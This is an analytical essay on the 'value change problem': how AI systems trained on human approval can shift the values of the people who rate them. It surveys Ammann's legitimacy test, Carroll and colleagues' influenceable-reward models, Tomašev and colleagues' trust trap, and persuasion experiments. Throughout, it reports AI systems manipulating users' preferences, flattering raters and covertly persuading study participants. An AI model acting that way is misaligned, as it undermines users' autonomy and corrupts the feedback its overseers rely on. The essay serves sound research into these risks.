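A step counter works the same way whether or not the walker comes to care about steps, but some AI systems change in response to the people who score them and may also change those people. Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers, the developer builds a model that predicts which answers they prefer, and training adjusts the chatbot until its answers score well on that model. Because the score depends on human approval, a system can raise it either by meeting people's standard or by moving that standard closer to what the system already does.

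Suppose the walker replaces her counter with an AI coach, and the developer trains it on users' weekly ratings. The coach could earn a good rating with a plan that helps her climb the stairs without losing her breath. It could also earn one by sending messages that persuade her that a good week is one in which she followed the plan. If weeks with such messages get better ratings, training will make the messages more common, even if nobody intends this. This differs from gaming because her standard changes and she sincerely means the higher rating.

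### Ammann's value change problem

Nora Ammann described the general problem in 2023, in a series of online posts, *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, and in a workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*. AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with what people want or value. Ammann argues that it must also ensure that AI systems neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Her argument has three premises:

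- Human values are malleable. They change over a lifetime, and people are often unsure what they value.
- Some changes of value are legitimate and others are not.
- AI systems can affect how people's values change, and they are becoming better able to do so.

To support the second premise, she compares people who come to love jazz. Daniel listens attentively for weeks, much as Callard's music student might. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion on its members. Both end up with the same love of jazz, so any difference in legitimacy must lie in how they came to it. Ammann's test is the degree of self-determination, meaning how far the person directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. A third person, Finley, becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommendation system keeps showing him videos about it. He could have stopped watching,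 but he never set out to learn about jazz, and the company designed the system mainly to make money. Ammann thinks his change is only partly legitimate.

The test concerns only the process, so it avoids the circularity of judging a new standard by the old one or by itself. It resembles the autonomy test, but Ammann applies it to the designer of a system as well as to the person who changes.

The first risk Ammann describes is that AI systems will cause illegitimate changes in what people value. A system that predicts what people will like also affects what they see, so it can create the tastes it predicts. The second risk is that AI systems will block legitimate changes. Here Ammann builds on Nguyen's work on how explicit values narrow attention. A firm that uses software to sort job applications will find people who meet its written criteria, but a human reader might have noticed an unusual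 applicant and realized that the criteria left something out. Similarly, an assistant that suggests hobbies to suit people's existing values makes them less likely to discover new values. Ammann considers this a harm for much the same reason that Mill wanted room for experiments in living.

One reader rejected the first premise. In his view, people's ultimate values are the ones they would not want to change, and what Ammann calls value change affects only the means to them. But he conceded that people do not distinguish well between ultimate values and means. The walker who came to care about the steps themselves seems to be an example.

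### Binding one's future self

Ammann says that self-determination does not settle every case, and she proposes to test her account on parenting and education. Readers who commented on her posts raised a harder problem. One imagined a person being paid a million dollars to take a pill that makes her one per cent more like a murderer. Each pill makes her more willing to take the next, so before the first she might sign a contract that forbids any more. She would sign freely, but her later self would just as freely want to break the contract. Another compared some good changes to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. A person might reasonably choose such a change even though she could not correct its course once it had begun.

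Ammann replied to the second reader that her test would sometimes rule out good changes, such as pressing a button that made everyone peaceful. She accepts this because she fears that giving up the test could lead to much worse outcomes. For reasons like Carlsmith's, she also doubts that asking what an idealized self would approve could replace the test.

That reply gives a reason for a strict test but leaves open which self should decide. The ability to reverse course usually favours the later self, and people often make commitments precisely so that they can't reverse course later.

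*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) opens with the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant has to go against either her earlier wishes or her current ones. In a variation, developers have trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction. It soothes her worries about her health because this satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat well, and she ends up truly satisfied.

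### A decision process with changing preferences

Researchers usually model a system that learns from rewards as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule for how each action leads from one state to the next, and a reward function that scores each step. The system tries to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest total reward.

In Carroll and colleagues' version, the person's preferences can change too. The person has a cognitive state, *θ*, which covers anything that affects how they evaluate what happens. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, *R<sub>θ</sub>*, so the same person may score the same step differently in different cognitive states. An action can change both the state of the world and *θ*. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no policy is best according to every cognitive state the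 person could reach.

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a believer at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary state. In his ordinary state, Bob gives the system 10 for doing nothing and −100 for showing him conspiracy theories, even if he imagines himself as a believer. Once he is a believer, he gives it −100 for doing nothing and 100 for showing them.

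Suppose Bob starts in his ordinary state and the process lasts three steps. The table shows the total score under each of four choices of whose preferences count.

| Preferences that judge every step | Do nothing throughout | Show conspiracy theories throughout | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's initial preferences | 30 | −300 | Do nothing |
| Bob's current preferences at each step | 30 | 100 | Show them |
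| Bob's final preferences | 30 | 300 | Show them |
| Preferences Bob would have had without the system | 30 | −300 | Do nothing |

The 100 in the second row is the sum of −100 from ordinary Bob at the first step and 100 from believing Bob at each of the next two. Over *H* steps, showing the theories scores −100 + 100(*H* − 1) and doing nothing scores 10*H*, so influence scores higher when there are three or more steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where there are two sets of preferences and the person can't return to the first after switching. If the person's average reward after the influence can exceed the best average without it, judging by current preferences will favour influence once the process is long enough.

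They argue that recommendation systems trained to maximize clicks over time come closest to judging by current preferences, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. They liken the standard method for training chatbots to judging by final preferences. Raters compare answers after reading them, so training can reward an answer that won them over by flattery, an authoritative tone or leaving something out.

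### Why none of the objectives is safe

Judging by Bob's initial preferences seems cautious only because he began as ordinary Bob. If he had begun as a believer, the same objective would favour keeping him one, and pulling him back if he began to doubt. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also imagine a therapy chatbot trained on what a troubled user endorses when he first arrives, which may be the habits of thought he came for help with.

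Initial preferences can even favour a change that the person will regret. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. If it did, he would come to dislike the life, but an assistant that judged by his initial preferences would keep encouraging him. Judging by the preferences he would have had without the assistant gives the same result, because he would have kept his ambition.

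Carroll and colleagues consider four more objectives:

- The system may maximize current satisfaction only if it leaves the person's preferences to develop as they would have without it. In most of their examples, this permits nothing but inaction.
- The system may look only one step ahead. This removes some reasons to influence people, but such a system may still serve clickbait, which pleases a reader now and destroys her trust later.
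- The designer may choose one set of preferences as the correct one. This works if the choice is right, but choosing well is the original problem.
- The system may act only in ways that every version of the person finds at least as good as inaction, and it must choose an option that cannot be improved for one version without making another worse off. In Bob's case, this again leaves only inaction.

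The last objective is like accepting only changes that make the department better off by both its old and new standards. It prevents outcomes that any version of the person would call harmful, but it gives no guidance when the versions disagree. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either permit unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. Neither failure occurs in every example, and their small examples show that the failures can happen but not how often.

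A defender of current preferences could say that the numbers are wrong. If ordinary Bob dreads becoming a believer, his penalty should grow with the number of years he would spend as one. Carroll and colleagues reply that believing Bob could then raise his own score to compensate, and the two could keep raising their numbers in response to each other. Adding their scores also requires a common unit, which they lack, as did the department's old and new standards.

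Another of their examples uses the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but when she is energized she does, even for times when she will be tired. Many people who would protect Bob from the conspiracy theories would want the trainer to nudge Diana. No formula that uses only these scores can recommend both protecting Bob and nudging Diana, because the two cases are mathematically identical.

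This suggests Ammann is right to look at the process, since the difference between Bob and Diana probably lies in facts the scores leave out. Conspiracy theories influence Bob by giving him false beliefs, whereas Diana knows what exercise is like and can ignore the trainer. A designer could add such facts to the model, but would first need to decide which of them make influence legitimate.

### Later theory

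Some later work focuses on what developers should do when the people giving feedback change their answers. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) notes that many systems rely on a snapshot of people's moral preferences, although these may shift over time. If a rater gives a different answer next month, she may have changed her standard or may just be inconsistent. A developer who mistakes a changed standard for inconsistency will train the system on values the rater no longer holds.

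In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose that developers aim to govern how AI systems influence people's preferences over time. They distinguish layers of preference, from passing wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values. They want changes in preferences to be coherent, endorsed on reflection, based on good information and protected from manipulation, and to leave people more capable under uncertainty. They also argue that checking whether preferences are satisfied cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that gets their approval by shaping what they want. That criticism is sound, but their criteria reuse tests with known weaknesses, such as reflective endorsement. Whoever sets limits on acceptable influence would also hold the kind of power over shared standards that the domination test examines.

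*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) studies Ammann's second risk with a mathematical model of a population whose members each have a personal assistant. For each user, *V* is what she values, *M* is the assistant's model of what she values, and *E* is the set of values that would serve her best in her present circumstances. At each step, the assistant moves *M* a fraction *λ* of the way towards *V*. The user's values move a fraction *w* of the way towards *E* as she learns from experience, and a fraction *α* towards *M* because she relies on the assistant. The full model also includes random exploration and the influence of friends.

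Without those two additions, if *E* moves steadily by *v* at each step, the user ends up trailing it by (*v*/*w*)(1 + *α*/*λ*). Suppose *v* is 0.01 and *w* is 0.1. Without an assistant, she trails by 0.1. With an assistant that pulls at a strength of *α* = 0.2 and updates slowly, at a rate of *λ* = 0.1, she trails by 0.3. If the assistant updates at a rate of 0.5 instead, she trails by 0.14.

She may not notice the problem. In the paper's model, how much she uses the assistant depends on how closely its model of her values matches them, not on how well either fits her circumstances. With slow updating, the gap between her values and the assistant's model of them is 0.1 however strongly the assistant pulls. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, because she keeps relying on an assistant that agrees with her while both fall behind her circumstances. They conclude that a fixed strength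 of alignment can lock people into outdated values, and that assistants should adapt over time.

The conclusion depends on treating *E* as the values worth moving towards. Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no prescriptive claims and that resisting social change is sometimes a moral necessity. But if a profession has come to make its decisions by rankings, an applicant who learns to judge schools by rank would count as well adapted under the model, and one who keeps caring about legal clinics would count as locked in. An assistant that updates quickly would also be quick to judge the walker's days by steps once she did.

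### Do AI systems shift people's values?

Earlier experiments mostly measured opinions and beliefs. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with GPT-4, a model from 2023, reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent on average. The effect lasted at least two months, but a person can learn that a theory is false without changing her standards.

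*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong. Participants rated how immoral eight actions were, from 1 to 9. One action was a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the conversations, the chatbot, which ran on ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro model, had secret instructions to lower a rating above 5 and raise one below 5. The other four conversations were about neutral topics. Participants rated the actions again straight afterwards, and 47 of them did so once more about two weeks later.

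| Average immorality rating | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral conversation | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The shifts lasted, whereas Etkin did not find a lasting effect after she removed a page count. Teng and colleagues describe the shifts as growing stronger, but the second and third ratings did not differ statistically significantly. Ratings of how much punishment people deserved changed less consistently.

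Very high and very low ratings tend to move towards the middle when people answer again, and the chatbot always pushed in that direction, so some of the shift may have happened without it. The neutral conversations are an imperfect check on this, because their averages combine high and low first ratings. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses rule out this explanation. They also infer that participants did not notice the persuasion, but their evidence is indirect at best, since it is that participants found both chatbots about equally likable and convincing.

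It is also unclear whether any standard changed. Participants rated the same eight actions each time, so they may have remembered an argument about one manager without changing their view of favouritism. Some became stricter about one action and more lenient about another, depending on which way the chatbot argued. That looks more like a set of separate opinions than a new standard. Having participants rate new cases two weeks later would have been a better test.

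The chatbot in that study had instructions to persuade. *Deflecting the Value Compass* reported a temporary shift towards a personal focus after conversations of up to ten minutes. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 scale points, compared with people who saw AI material without a conversation. The study could not separate the effect of the conversation from that of the extra time and reflection. Even a temporary shift could affect a decision someone makes during the conversation. It could also affect a training score if the user rates the chatbot right after talking to it, while the shift lasts.

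People may also come to prefer the system itself. Experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that sharing emotions with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time, but they made that choice immediately after the conversation. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants in every group found the chatbot more competent and useful over repeated sessions and felt closer to it. They also volunteered more information about themselves, though the study does not claim that closeness caused this. These are changes in attitudes to a chatbot, and someone can grow fond of a chatbot without adopting its standards, though fondness could make those standards easier to pick up.

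Studies over months would be more informative, but they are hard to run. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that participants drop out and that people who know researchers are recording their conversations may talk to a chatbot differently.

Even good long-term studies of this kind would show only what conversations with a finished system do to people, not whether training on approval makes systems more likely to change people's standards. Carroll and colleagues' model shows only that it could. Training may more often reward a chatbot for agreeing with people, since that wins approval without changing anyone's mind. In that case, Ammann's second risk would be the more common one. A developer could investigate both by having users judge a fixed set of cases before they start using a system and again a year later, then comparing any change in their judgments with the change among users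 of a version trained without user ratings.
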